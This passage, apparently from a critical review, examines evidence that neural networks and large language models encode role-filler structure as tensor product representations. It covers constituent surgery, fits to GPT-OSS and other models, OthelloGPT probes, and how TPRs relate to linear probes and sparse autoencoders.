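new vector = old vector − opposite:2 − left:26 + around:3 + left:22

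If the edit works, the decoder's output changes from two left turns and a jump to four repetitions of a left turn and a jump.

Soulos and colleagues also made several edits in a row. In one example they started with "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and replaced "run" with "look", "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice" and "opposite" with "around". The decoder's output was correct after each of the five edits, and the final output was 12 walks and three looks, each preceded by a right turn. They report high accuracy even for long series of edits, with a standard deviation below one percentage point across three runs. They swapped only words that are interchangeable everywhere in the grammar, and did not replace "and" or "after" because changing either would alter most of the roles.

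Steady accuracy over many edits is to be expected, because errors do not accumulate. The network's vector for the original command is the fitted vector plus an error e. Each edit subtracts fitted parts and adds others, so after any number of edits the result is the fitted vector for the new command plus the same e. Since the decoder already handled most fitted vectors correctly, it should handle most edited ones too. The surgery does provide evidence about e, which comes from the old command and could have pulled the output back towards it. Apparently it rarely did, so the decoder's behaviour depended on the parts that the TPR describes and not on some trace of the original that the fit had missed. Soulos and colleagues connect this to Fodor's demand of connectionists that each constituent must have effects of its own.

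### Why a fit can fail

A recurrent network can compute almost any function from lists to vectors, and very few of these functions are TPRs. In their 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues illustrate how restrictive the form is. If a network encodes lists of letters with left-to-right roles, its vectors must satisfy:

v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z)

This holds because Q in first place and S in second place both cancel, leaving V, M and Z in their places. The same must be true for every other choice of letters. Ordinary training does not enforce such equations, and the low scores in the tables show that networks often violate the ones a particular scheme implies.

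Extra adjustable parameters do not explain the successful fits either. For lists of up to six letters, the neighbours scheme has 729 possible roles and the bidirectional scheme has 21, yet bidirectional roles fitted better on all the tasks that depended on order. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles have the same number of adjustable parameters, but their scores for a single network have differed by as much as 0.9.

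### What a good fit leaves open

High substitution accuracy shows that the fitted TPR contains everything the decoder needs, but not that the target network's vectors contain everything in the TPR. For example, a bidirectional scheme will perfectly fit a network that records only left-to-right position, because the fitting can give the roles (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on the same vector, which then means "first". Bidirectional roles can mimic right-to-left roles in the same way. The evidence that the copying network recorded distance from the end is therefore the fall in accuracy to 0.87 when the scheme left that distance out, not the score of 0.99 by itself.

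To find exactly what a network encodes, one would have to simplify a successful scheme until any further simplification made it less accurate. McCoy and colleagues chose not to do this because they wanted to know whether networks use TPRs at all, not which TPRs they use.

The digit results also don't show whether the network's encodings of the same digit in different positions have anything in common. In the main digit experiments, the digit and role vectors had 20 numbers each, so the ten digit vectors can be linearly independent, as can the six left-to-right role vectors. If they are, the 60 possible products of a digit and a role are also independent, and the matrix M can map each product to any vector. The decomposition would fit equally well if "3 in first place" and "3 in second place" were unrelated primitives in the network, as in the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected.

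Fits with smaller vectors are more informative. For the network that reversed lists, McCoy and colleagues still reached a substitution accuracy of 0.90 with five numbers per digit, and 0.82 with three. Ten digit vectors cannot be linearly independent in so few dimensions, so the arrangement of the digits in each position has to be a linear transformation of a pattern shared by all positions. Unrelated primitives would be unlikely to fit such a pattern. A more direct test is to withhold some pairings from the fitting, as McCoy and colleagues later did with language models.

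The results also don't show that binding a digit to its role requires the tensor product. Multiplying the two vectors number by number (the first with the first, the second with the second and so on) fitted the reversing network just as well (0.99) when each vector had 60 numbers, and it used far fewer adjustable parameters. This is a special case of the formula with M, because the products it needs are on the diagonal of the tensor product's matrix and M can discard the rest. But it can lack an attractive property of TPRs, the ability to recover each filler independently.

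In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The larger networks, which encoded each sequence as a vector of 512 or 1,024 numbers, stored each position in a separate part of the vector space. When the researchers replaced the parts for some positions with those from another sequence, the output changed as expected 91 and 100 per cent of the time. In the two smallest networks, with vectors of 48 and 64 numbers, the replacement never produced the expected output, although these networks repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences correctly.

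The small networks marked each symbol's position by the size of its vector. For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence "a b b" is then (1, 0.11) and "a b a" is (1.01, 0.1). The largest number identifies the first symbol. After subtracting that symbol's vector, the largest remaining number identifies the second, and repeating the step identifies the third. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. It can do this because each symbol it produces becomes its next input. Both linear and nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once.

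Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the hypothesis that networks store all their features as directions in space, but it is not obviously a counterexample to the TPR. To change a symbol, they subtracted its vector, scaled for its position, and added the new symbol's vector with the same scaling. This is constituent surgery with elementwise multiplication, and it worked 87 per cent of the time in the network with a hidden state of 64 numbers. A tensor product decomposition with left-to-right roles could therefore fit such a network well, even though no linear operation could unbind the second symbol.

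The digit networks of McCoy and colleagues had vectors of about this size, but their decoders did not receive their own previous outputs, so they could not have peeled off layers in this way. When Csordás and colleagues removed that feedback from their own small networks, the positions again had separate parts of the space. Decoders that do receive their previous outputs, as in today's language models, could peel off layers, so high substitution accuracy does not guarantee that unbinding would work for them.

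## Tensor product decomposition of large language models

Researchers who decompose a language model have to choose which of its vectors to fit. In their 2026 work, McCoy and colleagues first decomposed the vector of the full stop at the end of a sentence, and later almost all the vectors that one model computes for a question.

Before that, they tested small networks on the copying, reversing and alternating tasks (they call the last one interleaving), using lists of letters. The networks had four designs: recurrent, feedforward, ordinary transformer and "bottleneck" transformer. In an ordinary transformer, each vector may need to encode only its own letter. The bottleneck transformer's decoder could use only the first vector, which therefore had to encode the whole list. With bidirectional roles, substitution accuracy averaged 0.973 for bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, and more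 than 0.99 for the other eleven combinations of design and task.

### What the full stop encodes

The full stop is the first place where a model that reads from left to right can store information about a whole sentence. Earlier research had also found that the vectors of punctuation marks reflect properties of the sentence, such as its sentiment. McCoy and colleagues examined seven open models, from GPT-2 to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, at five layers each. None of these models has a component that takes in a full stop's vector and repeats the sentence, so the researchers had to supply one:

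1. Run many sentences through the language model and record the full stop's vector at one layer.
2. Train a separate transformer, the reader, to reproduce each sentence from that vector alone.
3. Fit a TPR to the same vectors, without using the reader.
4. Give the fitted vectors to the reader, with no further training, and measure how often it reproduces the entire sentence.

The second step tests whether the information is present, and the fourth tests whether it has the form of a TPR. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reader was always right with either kind of vector. For lists of three to five nouns, it typically reproduced more than 85 per cent word for word from the real vectors, and did about as well with a TPR that used bidirectional roles. A scheme in which each word's role is the word before it did much worse, even though it had 301 roles and the bidirectional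 scheme had only 12.

If every sentence follows the same pattern, the subject is always the second word, and experiments cannot distinguish a model that encodes "subject" from one that encodes "second". McCoy and colleagues therefore also used sentences of varying structure, with passives, relative clauses and clauses beginning with words like "after". They compared bidirectional roles with syntactic ones, which record the chain of grammatical links from a word to the root of the sentence, such as "adjective describing the subject of the main verb". The bidirectional roles fitted much better.

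This result surprised the researchers because structural probes can recover so much syntax. It might have arisen because they had trained the readers to reproduce words in order, so they trained new readers to write out the sentence's syntax tree instead and gave them the same fitted vectors. Bidirectional roles still did best. The full stop's vector seems to record mainly word order, from which a reader can learn to work out the tree. This doesn't conflict with the structural probe results, because those probes use the vectors of all the words in a sentence.

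### Fitted vectors that work better than the originals

On the complex sentences, the readers did better with fitted vectors than with real ones, often by a large margin. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the reader reproduced 71 per cent of sentences from the real vectors and 96 per cent from vectors fitted with bidirectional roles. This seems odd, because the reader was trained only on the real vectors, which the fitted ones approximate.

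McCoy and colleagues propose that this result arises because the real vectors have a symbolic structure but realise it imperfectly. On this account, the component that reads the vectors learns to rely on the structure and makes mistakes where it is imprecise, whereas the fitted vectors realise it exactly. The researchers take this as support for Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them.

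A simpler explanation is that fitting averages out variation unrelated to the words and their positions. Suppose that "polite" in second place adds 1, on average, to a vector in some direction, and that the reader produces the word only if the vector has at least 0.5 in that direction. In real vectors the amount varies between sentences and sometimes drops to 0.4, so the reader misses the word. A TPR gives each pair the same contribution in every sentence, and fitting sets that contribution near the average. The fitted vector therefore has about 1 every time, and the reader makes fewer mistakes. This would happen whatever caused the variation.

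The comparison also favours the fitted vectors because the researchers build them from the correct words and positions. If a real vector has lost all trace of an adjective, the fitted one still contains it. The 96 per cent therefore shows how well the reader can use a clean code, not how much of each sentence the language model has stored.

Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a fit with syntactic roles averages in the same way and did much worse. McCoy and colleagues argue that the real vectors must contain the pattern the reader learned from them, since the reader benefits only if the fitted vectors keep that pattern.

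The variation may not be a flaw in the pattern. A language model computes essentially the same vector each time it processes a given sentence, so the variation is not random interference. It may distort the role-filler pairs, or it may be other information that the model stores in the same vector, such as predictions about the next sentence. If it is other information, the pairs could be exact, and the reader may just not have learned to ignore the rest.

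These vectors do seem to contain a good deal else. Zhang and McCoy used simple sentences of one pattern and fitted TPRs to the full stop's vector in the last layer of three language models. The fits explained 64 to 74 per cent of the variance, compared with 90 to 94 per cent for three models designed to produce sentence vectors. I don't think the reader's scores can show whether the unexplained variance in the language models comes from damage to the structure or from other content.

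### Answering questions from fitted vectors

To find out whether a language model uses the structure itself, McCoy and colleagues put fitted vectors into GPT-OSS and had it answer questions from them. They used six tasks, which these simplified examples illustrate:

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
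| Running code | A function reverses a list, and the list is U, C. | C, U |
| Passives | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spies helped the poet. | The spies help the poet. |
| Questions | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

The actual prompts were harder. The code prompts, for instance, defined two functions and two lists and then applied one function to one list. Many sentences contained relative clauses. With its own vectors, GPT-OSS got 76 per cent of the syllogisms right, 94 per cent of the passives and more than 96 per cent of each of the other tasks.

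Each prompt began with instructions and at least one solved example, which were the same for every question. McCoy and colleagues left the vectors for this part unchanged, but replaced those of all later input tokens with fitted vectors at all 25 layers, so that GPT-OSS's normal processing of the question could not affect the result. GPT-OSS still had to work out the answer, but its only information about the question came from the fitted vectors.

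They compared five role schemes. In "The spy helped the poet", the schemes predict that the vector for "helped" contains the following pairs:

| Role scheme | Contents of the vector for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | The, spy and helped, all with the same role |
| Linear, own word only | helped: (2, 0) |
| Linear, all words so far | The: (0, 2); spy: (1, 1); helped: (2, 0) |
| Task-specific, own word only | helped: verb |
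| Task-specific, all words so far | The: subject determiner–verb; spy: subject noun–verb; helped: verb–verb |

The roles in the last row combine the position of the earlier word with that of the current one, so an earlier word can affect the vectors for different later words in different ways. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, "tall" probably affects the vector for "poet", which it describes, differently from the vector for "spy".

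This last scheme gave the best results on all six tasks. Its average accuracy was always close to that of GPT-OSS with its own vectors, with the largest gap (2.36 percentage points) in arithmetic. On the three language tasks, the linear scheme that included all words so far was nearly as good. The best scheme had the most roles in five of the six tasks, which could have given it an advantage, but for syllogisms it had fewer than its linear counterpart (1,772 against 1,956). In the code task, the task-specific scheme with only the word itself had 99 roles and still did slightly better than the linear scheme for all words, which had 1,329.

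The arithmetic result is more impressive than it may look, because a TPR adds separate contributions from each number, and such a sum cannot in general equal the product of two numbers. If GPT-OSS ordinarily computes −6 × 3 while processing the question, the replacement removes most of that computation, and the model must then have multiplied the numbers when it produced the answer. This extra work might explain why the gap was largest in arithmetic.

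The syllogism results bear on the puzzle of the full stops. If GPT-OSS's own vectors were a blurred version of a cleaner code, replacing them with the clean version might have improved its reasoning. The model's original accuracy of 76 per cent left room for improvement, but the replacement changed it by no more than about two points. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because the model may encode the premises correctly and make its logical mistakes later.

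However, the researchers built a lot of knowledge into the roles. A number's role in arithmetic includes its place in the expression, whether it is negative and which operators have appeared so far. In the code task, a letter's role includes the list it belongs to, and tracking this is much of what makes the task difficult. The experiment shows that GPT-OSS can work from vectors organised by these roles, but the model may rely on only some of the distinctions the roles make.

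### Editing a word's role

Constituent surgery can test whether GPT-OSS responds to individual role-filler pairs. It is harder in GPT-OSS than in a recurrent encoder because, under the best role scheme, each word affects the vectors of all later tokens. McCoy and colleagues therefore edited every vector that should change under that scheme.

Take "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and suppose we want GPT-OSS to behave as if "polite" described the economists. The role scheme predicts that these vectors, among others, should differ in how they encode "polite":

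| Vector | In the original sentence | In "The polite economists stopped the tourists" |
|---|---|---|
| economists | no trace of "polite" | polite: subject adjective–subject noun |
| stopped | no trace of "polite" | polite: subject adjective–verb |
| tourists | polite: object adjective–object noun | polite: subject adjective–object noun |
| full stop | polite: object adjective–punctuation | polite: subject adjective–punctuation |

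The edit to the vector for "tourists" is then:

new vector = old vector − polite:(object adjective–object noun) + polite:(subject adjective–object noun)

The full stop's vector needs a similar exchange, while the vectors for "economists" and "stopped" only gain a pair. The role of "polite" in its own vector must also change. All of these changes are made at every layer. If the edit works, GPT-OSS outputs "The polite economists stop the tourists" when asked to put the sentence into the present tense. Edits that moved adjectives this way succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

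McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. The types included:

- changing a number, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which changes the answer from −14 to −34 (97.8 per cent)
- swapping two numbers in an expression (97.8 per cent)
- moving a letter from one Python list to another (95.0 per cent)
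- moving a relative clause from the object to the subject (95.8 per cent)
- moving a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject (89.2 per cent)

Moving a relative clause means editing many pairs at once, and in the researchers' example it also requires GPT-OSS to make the verb inside the clause plural. These results are quite convincing because the researchers trained the fits only to resemble GPT-OSS's vectors, not to change its behaviour. Some other methods train an edit directly until it changes the model's behaviour as desired, which makes success easier to achieve but harder to interpret.

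The edits could not have worked by altering a built-in position code either. Early transformers added a position vector to each word's vector, but GPT-OSS uses position only when it computes the attention weights between tokens. Any information about roles in its vectors must therefore come from training.

A subtler possibility is that the edits changed a word's numbered place in the sentence and not its grammatical role. To check this, McCoy and colleagues looked for pairs of edits that are the same in linear terms but different in grammatical terms. In both of these sentences, for example, the edit moves "popular" from fifth place to eighth, so that it describes the librarian:

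- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In the first sentence, "popular" moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object itself. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If only the numbered places mattered, the vectors for the first edit should also work on the second sentence, and vice versa.

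Across eight comparisons of this kind, the edits succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on the sentences they were meant for. On the other sentence of the pair, the success rate was 7 per cent or less in 12 of 16 cases. In the remaining four, all involving relative clauses, it was 38 to 61 per cent. GPT-OSS evidently uses grammatical roles in these tasks, though linear order may also have some influence.

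The researchers also edited only the word's own vector, leaving its traces in other vectors unchanged. Changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. So GPT-OSS seems to get a word's identity mostly from the word's own vector, while information about how the words fit together is spread over many vectors.

The filler edits are weaker evidence for binding than the role edits. Each word in a transformer has its own vector from the start, so turning "spy" into "astronaut" is much like changing the input. Role edits, such as making "polite" describe a different noun, have no such shortcut. Their success shows that the model responds to the pairing of a word with its position, although the "constituent" they change is not in any one place.

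### Predicting pairs missing from the fit

Even successful edits do not show that the network's representations of "polite as subject adjective" and "polite as object adjective" have anything in common. When the filler and role vectors are long, as in the main digit experiments, the decomposition can fit each filler-role pair independently of the others. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with a network whose encoder they built without any shared structure. The encoder assigned a random vector to each combination of letter and position and added these vectors up, and tensor product decomposition still fitted it well.

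The researchers therefore left some pairs out of the fitting, such as C in third place, and tested the fitted vectors on lists that contained them. The fit failed completely on the withheld pairs for the encoder with random vectors, but worked well on them for a TPR encoder that the researchers had built.

To interpret the scores for trained networks, we need to know how well a fit could do without any shared structure. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the fitting never included A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. A good fit will put M, Q and W in the right places. Let us generously assume that it also conveys which three letters are left over. Without shared structure, it can do no better than assign them at random to the three empty places. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways of doing this and only one is right, so the expected accuracy is 1/6. With n withheld pairs there are n! possible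 orders, and the baseline is 1/n!:

| Withheld pairs in the example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.008 |

When only one pair is withheld, the baseline is perfect because the leftover letter must go in the empty place. Therefore, only examples with several withheld pairs can provide evidence of shared structure.

When examples contained several withheld pairs, accuracy was well above the baseline for 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task among the small networks. It was also well above the baseline for the full stops in all seven language models, except at the first layer in some cases, and for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS. Each language-model task used a rigid sentence pattern, so a noun withheld from the subject role was also missing from the corresponding numbered place. The fit therefore could not learn about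 the pair indirectly.

McCoy and colleagues added a penalty to the fitting that encourages it to use as few dimensions as possible for the filler and role vectors, which leaves less room for unrelated pairs. In preliminary tests on the full stops of Gemma, Llama and OLMo, accuracy on examples with five withheld pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The penalty can make the fit recover shared structure that is already in the target network, but it can't create that structure.

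The two exceptions are arithmetic in GPT-OSS and the ordinary transformers that interleaved letters. In the preliminary tests with two withheld pairs, accuracy on arithmetic was 0.43, below the baseline of 0.5, while accuracy on the other five tasks ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. McCoy and colleagues point out that noise or other extraneous factors could cause a failure even if the network has shared structure.

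The small number of digits may be one such factor. The experiment withheld three of the ten digits from each place, so the fit had to estimate how GPT-OSS encodes a withheld digit, such as a 4 in second place, from the seven digits included there. If the ten digits have largely independent vectors, seven are not enough to determine the other three. In the code task, by contrast, the fit included 22 of the 26 letters for each place in a list.

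For the interleaving transformers, the fit was perfect on the withheld pairs used to choose the strength of the penalty, but it did not clearly beat the baseline on the different pairs in the final test. The result may therefore depend heavily on which letters and positions are missing.

These pairs were new to the fit but not to the network. A network whose vectors have reusable parts may still fail on combinations that were absent from its training data. McCoy and colleagues mention networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject and often made mistakes when it was the object.

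They suggest an explanation based on word2vec, an older system that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors approximately satisfy equations such as king − man + woman = queen. But word2vec is a lookup table, so it would have no suitable vector for "queen" if the word had never appeared in its training text, however regular the other vectors were. A larger network might similarly learn a regular arrangement for the combinations in its training data without being able to extend it to new ones.

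### Templates, hand-chosen roles and one main model

Almost all the sentences, sums and programs in these experiments came from templates or small artificial grammars. A short conventional program could solve any of the tasks perfectly, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. Networks might well use tidy role-filler codes for such material and messier representations for ordinary text, where idioms, ambiguity and background knowledge also matter.

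McCoy and colleagues also chose every role scheme themselves. They could do this because everyone agrees on the parts of an arithmetic expression, but people don't agree on the parts of a newspaper article or a conversation. Soulos and colleagues had shown that a network can learn its own roles for short artificial commands, but McCoy and colleagues did not try this with a language model. They also used the same scheme at every layer of GPT-OSS, although different layers probably encode different things.

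As with the recurrent networks, a good fit does not show which binding operation the model uses, because the main alternatives to the tensor product are all special cases of a tensor product representation followed by a linear transformation.

McCoy and colleagues tested the model's own answers for only one large model, GPT-OSS, partly because the experiments took more than 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Zhang and McCoy came closest to replicating the work, but their study is not independent because McCoy took part in both. They studied GPT-OSS, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-13B on prompts that describe an actor seeing a student and then ask the model to complete a passive version with the right word, "actor".

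In activation patching, a standard technique, researchers copy one vector from a similar prompt, such as one about a linguist, and measure how far the model's answer shifts towards "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead added the difference that a fitted TPR predicted between the two subjects. Across all layers and word positions, the two methods' effects had a correlation above 0.999 in each model. This extends the evidence to two more language models, but only for changing a filler in a single sentence pattern. The role edits, which are the stronger evidence for binding, still come only from GPT-OSS.

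## Whether role-filler structure underlies linear probes

Most research on the internals of language models uses simpler tools than tensor product decomposition. For example, researchers use linear probes to look for a direction in a network's vectors that corresponds to some concept. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each concept has its own vector and that a network's hidden vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, if "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

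*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample could be one of the features it doesn't cover. The survey therefore recommends testing the hypothesis separately for each model, layer, feature and dataset.

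### Directions for words in positions

A sum of concept vectors is a good way to represent an unordered set, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), but it doesn't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". The simplest fix is to use a separate direction for every filler in every role, such as "cats as subject", a scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, this requires a million directions. A vector space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so fitting them in is less of an obstacle than having to learn each one separately.

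A TPR is also a sum of vectors for such pairs. After the linear transformation, "cats" as the subject always contributes the same vector, W(cats ⊗ subject). But in a TPR, all the pair vectors must be computed from one set of filler vectors, one set of role vectors and one matrix W. If a network has a direction for each filler in each role, we can test whether those directions fit this pattern.

### A probe for the game of Othello

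Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, examined whether role-filler structure underlies linear probes in OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello to predict which moves are legal next. The transcripts list moves, such as D3 and E3, without describing the board, yet linear probes can read the state of the board from the model's vectors. Probes for black and white discs were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99 per cent. These ordinary probes need a separate direction for each of the three possible states (mine, yours or empty) of each of the 64 squares, or 192 directions in total.

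Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg treated the squares as roles and the three states, which they call colours, as fillers. Their TPR probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each colour, and a linear map that turns the hidden vector into a matrix B. The score for colour c on square s is then:

score(s, c) = r_s B f_c

Suppose that B = [[2, −1], [0, 1]], that the vectors for squares D3 and C4 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the colour vectors are mine = (1, −1), yours = (−1, −1) and empty = (0, 1). Multiplying D3's vector by B gives the top row, (2, −1), which scores 3 for mine and −1 for each of the others, so the probe predicts "mine". C4's vector gives the bottom row, (0, 1), which scores highest for empty. The real colour vectors had a similar layout, with one axis separating empty from occupied squares and another separating the two players.

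The TPR probe, with 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, was also 99 per cent accurate. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the 192 separate directions. This comparison overstates the saving, because only the differences between a square's three scores affect the answer. Ordinary probes therefore need only two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters, and the TPR probe uses about 14 per cent fewer than that.

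Lee and colleagues also compressed the 192 directions with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard technique that ignores squares and colours. The compressed directions were only 85 per cent accurate with about as many parameters as the TPR probe, and they needed roughly 50 per cent more parameters to reach 99 per cent accuracy. This suggests that squares and colours are a good way to organise the directions. But some of the gap is probably because the TPR probe was trained for accuracy in its compressed form, while the other directions were compressed after training and not retrained.

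### What the compressed probe adds

If each square's vector has 64 numbers, the probe can give each square its own row of B. The first square's vector could be a 1 followed by 63 zeros, the second's could have its 1 in second place, and so on. The linear map can then fill each row with any values, so the TPR probe is just the ordinary probes in another notation. The direction that Lee and colleagues calculated from such a probe for each square and colour matched the direction from ordinary training almost perfectly.

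With fewer than 64 numbers, the squares have to share dimensions, so their directions must follow a common pattern. The implied directions were still very similar to those of the ordinary probes. This isn't very surprising, since both kinds of probe are trained to decode the same boards from the same vectors.

Lee and colleagues also edited the board inside the model. To change a disc on D3 from mine to yours, they replaced one product of square and colour in B with another, converted this into a change to the hidden vector, and applied it at every layer. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and the average number of errors was close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. The edits confirm that the model uses its information about the board. They aren't evidence for the TPR over ordinary probes, because edits using ordinary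 probe directions worked about as well.

A control experiment shows that the probe's accuracy doesn't favour the TPR either. Lee and colleagues gave each of the 192 combinations of square and colour a random vector and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. The vectors therefore had no shared structure, yet a TPR probe decoded the boards with 99 per cent accuracy.

The better evidence is in the arrangement of the square vectors. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors. With OthelloGPT, about 60 per cent of these were true neighbours on the board, and most of the rest were in the same row, column or diagonal. They then measured how much of the variation in similarity between squares depended on how many rows and columns apart the squares were:

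| What the TPR probe read | Variation explained by distance on the board (R²) |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's vectors | 0.54 |
| Sums of random vectors, real boards | 0.24 |
| Boards with randomly coloured squares | 0.03 |

Real boards produce some of this pattern on their own, presumably because nearby discs often have related colours, but OthelloGPT's vectors show considerably more of it. This is good evidence that the model's directions for different squares are related, but weaker evidence that squares and colours are separate factors. The model could use similar directions for neighbouring squares without arranging the squares in the same way for every colour. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT represents the board as a TPR.

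### Deriving analogies and probes from the TPR equation

Zhang and McCoy argue more broadly that TPRs can explain why several popular methods for studying networks work. They used the TPRs they had fitted to three language models and three sentence-vector models to calculate what each method should find. The sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs.

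The simplest case is the vector analogy. If v is a sentence's vector and the sentences follow the TPR equation, then:

v(the lawyer will help the poet) − v(the doctor will help the poet) = W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject)

The shared parts cancel, as in McCoy and colleagues' sentence analogies, so replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject is the same step in every sentence. Adding that step to the vector for "the doctor will see the chef" should give the vector for "the lawyer will see the chef". In ModernBERT, one of the sentence-vector models, actual steps for the same replacement had an average cosine similarity to one another of 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the step calculated from the TPR was 0.94. Across the models, calculated steps led to the right sentence in analogies at least as often as actual steps did.

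A linear probe for the subject follows from unbinding:

1. Subtract b from the hidden vector and reverse W, which gives an estimate of the TPR matrix.
2. Multiply that matrix by the unbinding vector for "subject", which gives an estimate of the filler's vector.
3. Multiply the result by each word's filler vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. The word with the highest total is the answer.

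Every step is linear, so the three combine into a single linear probe that needs no further training. A probe for the object differs only in its unbinding vector. The first step is the least secure, because the TPR may have far more numbers than the hidden vector. In Zhang and McCoy's small recurrent networks, the TPR had 4,096 numbers and the hidden vector had 256, so W could not be reversed exactly. They used an approximate reversal and acknowledge that they have no principled explanation of why it works.

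It does usually work well:

| Model and role | Trained probe (%) | Constructed probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| ModernBERT, object | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma, subject | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, subject | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, object | 99.9 | 98.3 |

The constructed probes also tended to fail where trained ones failed. In one recurrent network that had learned to reverse sequences of six symbols, trained probes for the six positions, from first to last, were 58.7, 85.8, 91.5, 98.4, 100 and 100 per cent accurate. The constructed probe for the first position was 57.3 per cent accurate. Accuracy was lowest for the first symbol, which the network outputs last, as one would expect from the onion representations that Csordás and colleagues described. The decoder still gave the right output for 99.96 per cent of the fitted vectors, so a good TPR fit does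 not imply that a linear probe will succeed.

Zhang and McCoy also built a sparse autoencoder from the fitted TPR. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Theirs had a feature for each of the 159 pairs of word and role. To compute the feature for "actor as subject", they unbound the subject, measured how closely the result matched the vector for "actor", and set negative values to zero. In five of the six models, when a sentence that contained a feature's pair was compared with one that didn't, the feature was more active on the first over 99 per cent of the time.

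These features reconstructed the language models' vectors with an R² (the share of the variation explained) of at least 0.98, while the TPRs explained only 0.64 to 0.74. This is probably because an autoencoder can give "actor as subject" a different strength in each sentence, whereas in a TPR the pair is either present or absent. If so, much of the variation the TPR misses lies along the same directions. The steps behind the analogies also explain why calculated differences worked as well as copied vectors in the activation patching experiments.

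### A probe trained to produce bound pairs

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, built the role-filler form into the probe's output. Their code gives each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 numbers, all either 1 or −1. It binds two concepts by multiplying their vectors number by number. The analogy "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" then becomes:

Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso

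A final step reduces each number in the sum to its sign. Multiplying by the vector for Mexico a second time cancels that vector, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. This leaves the vector for peso plus noise.

Bronzini and colleagues gave six language models such analogies without the last word, and trained a probe, a three-layer network, to turn each model's internal state into the code for the complete analogy. For the best model, the probe's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the correct code, compared with about 0.5 when they shuffled the inputs. They also tested the probe on analogies in different wording ("Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to"). On average it found the missing concept in 83 per cent of cases, and both the concept and its partner in 76 per cent. In about 90 per cent of mathematical analogies, such as those based on doubling a number, it found no concept.

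These results are weak evidence of how the language models bind concepts, because the probe would produce bound pairs however the models stored the information. The probe also has 55 to 71 million parameters and was tested on the same pairs it was trained on, so it could have learned that Mexico goes with peso and supplied "peso" whenever it detected Mexico in a question about currencies. Shuffling the inputs doesn't rule this out, because it also removes the information about Mexico. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate what a probe decodes from what it has learned. Their main design also cannot convert an edited code back into a language model's state, so it cannot test whether the model uses the pairs.

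### Would unrelated pair vectors do as well?

Suppose a model simply adds up unrelated vectors for "doctor as subject", "help as verb" and so on. Replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject still changes every sentence's vector by the same amount, the vector for "lawyer as subject" minus the one for "doctor as subject". If these word-role vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can detect each of them. A sparse autoencoder can use them as its features, and patching can swap one for another.

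Zhang and McCoy's derivations therefore depend mainly on addition and hardly on the tensor product. Addition is still a substantial claim, because it requires "doctor" as the subject to contribute the same vector whatever the verb and object are, and a network could easily violate this. But addition holds equally for the primitive features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

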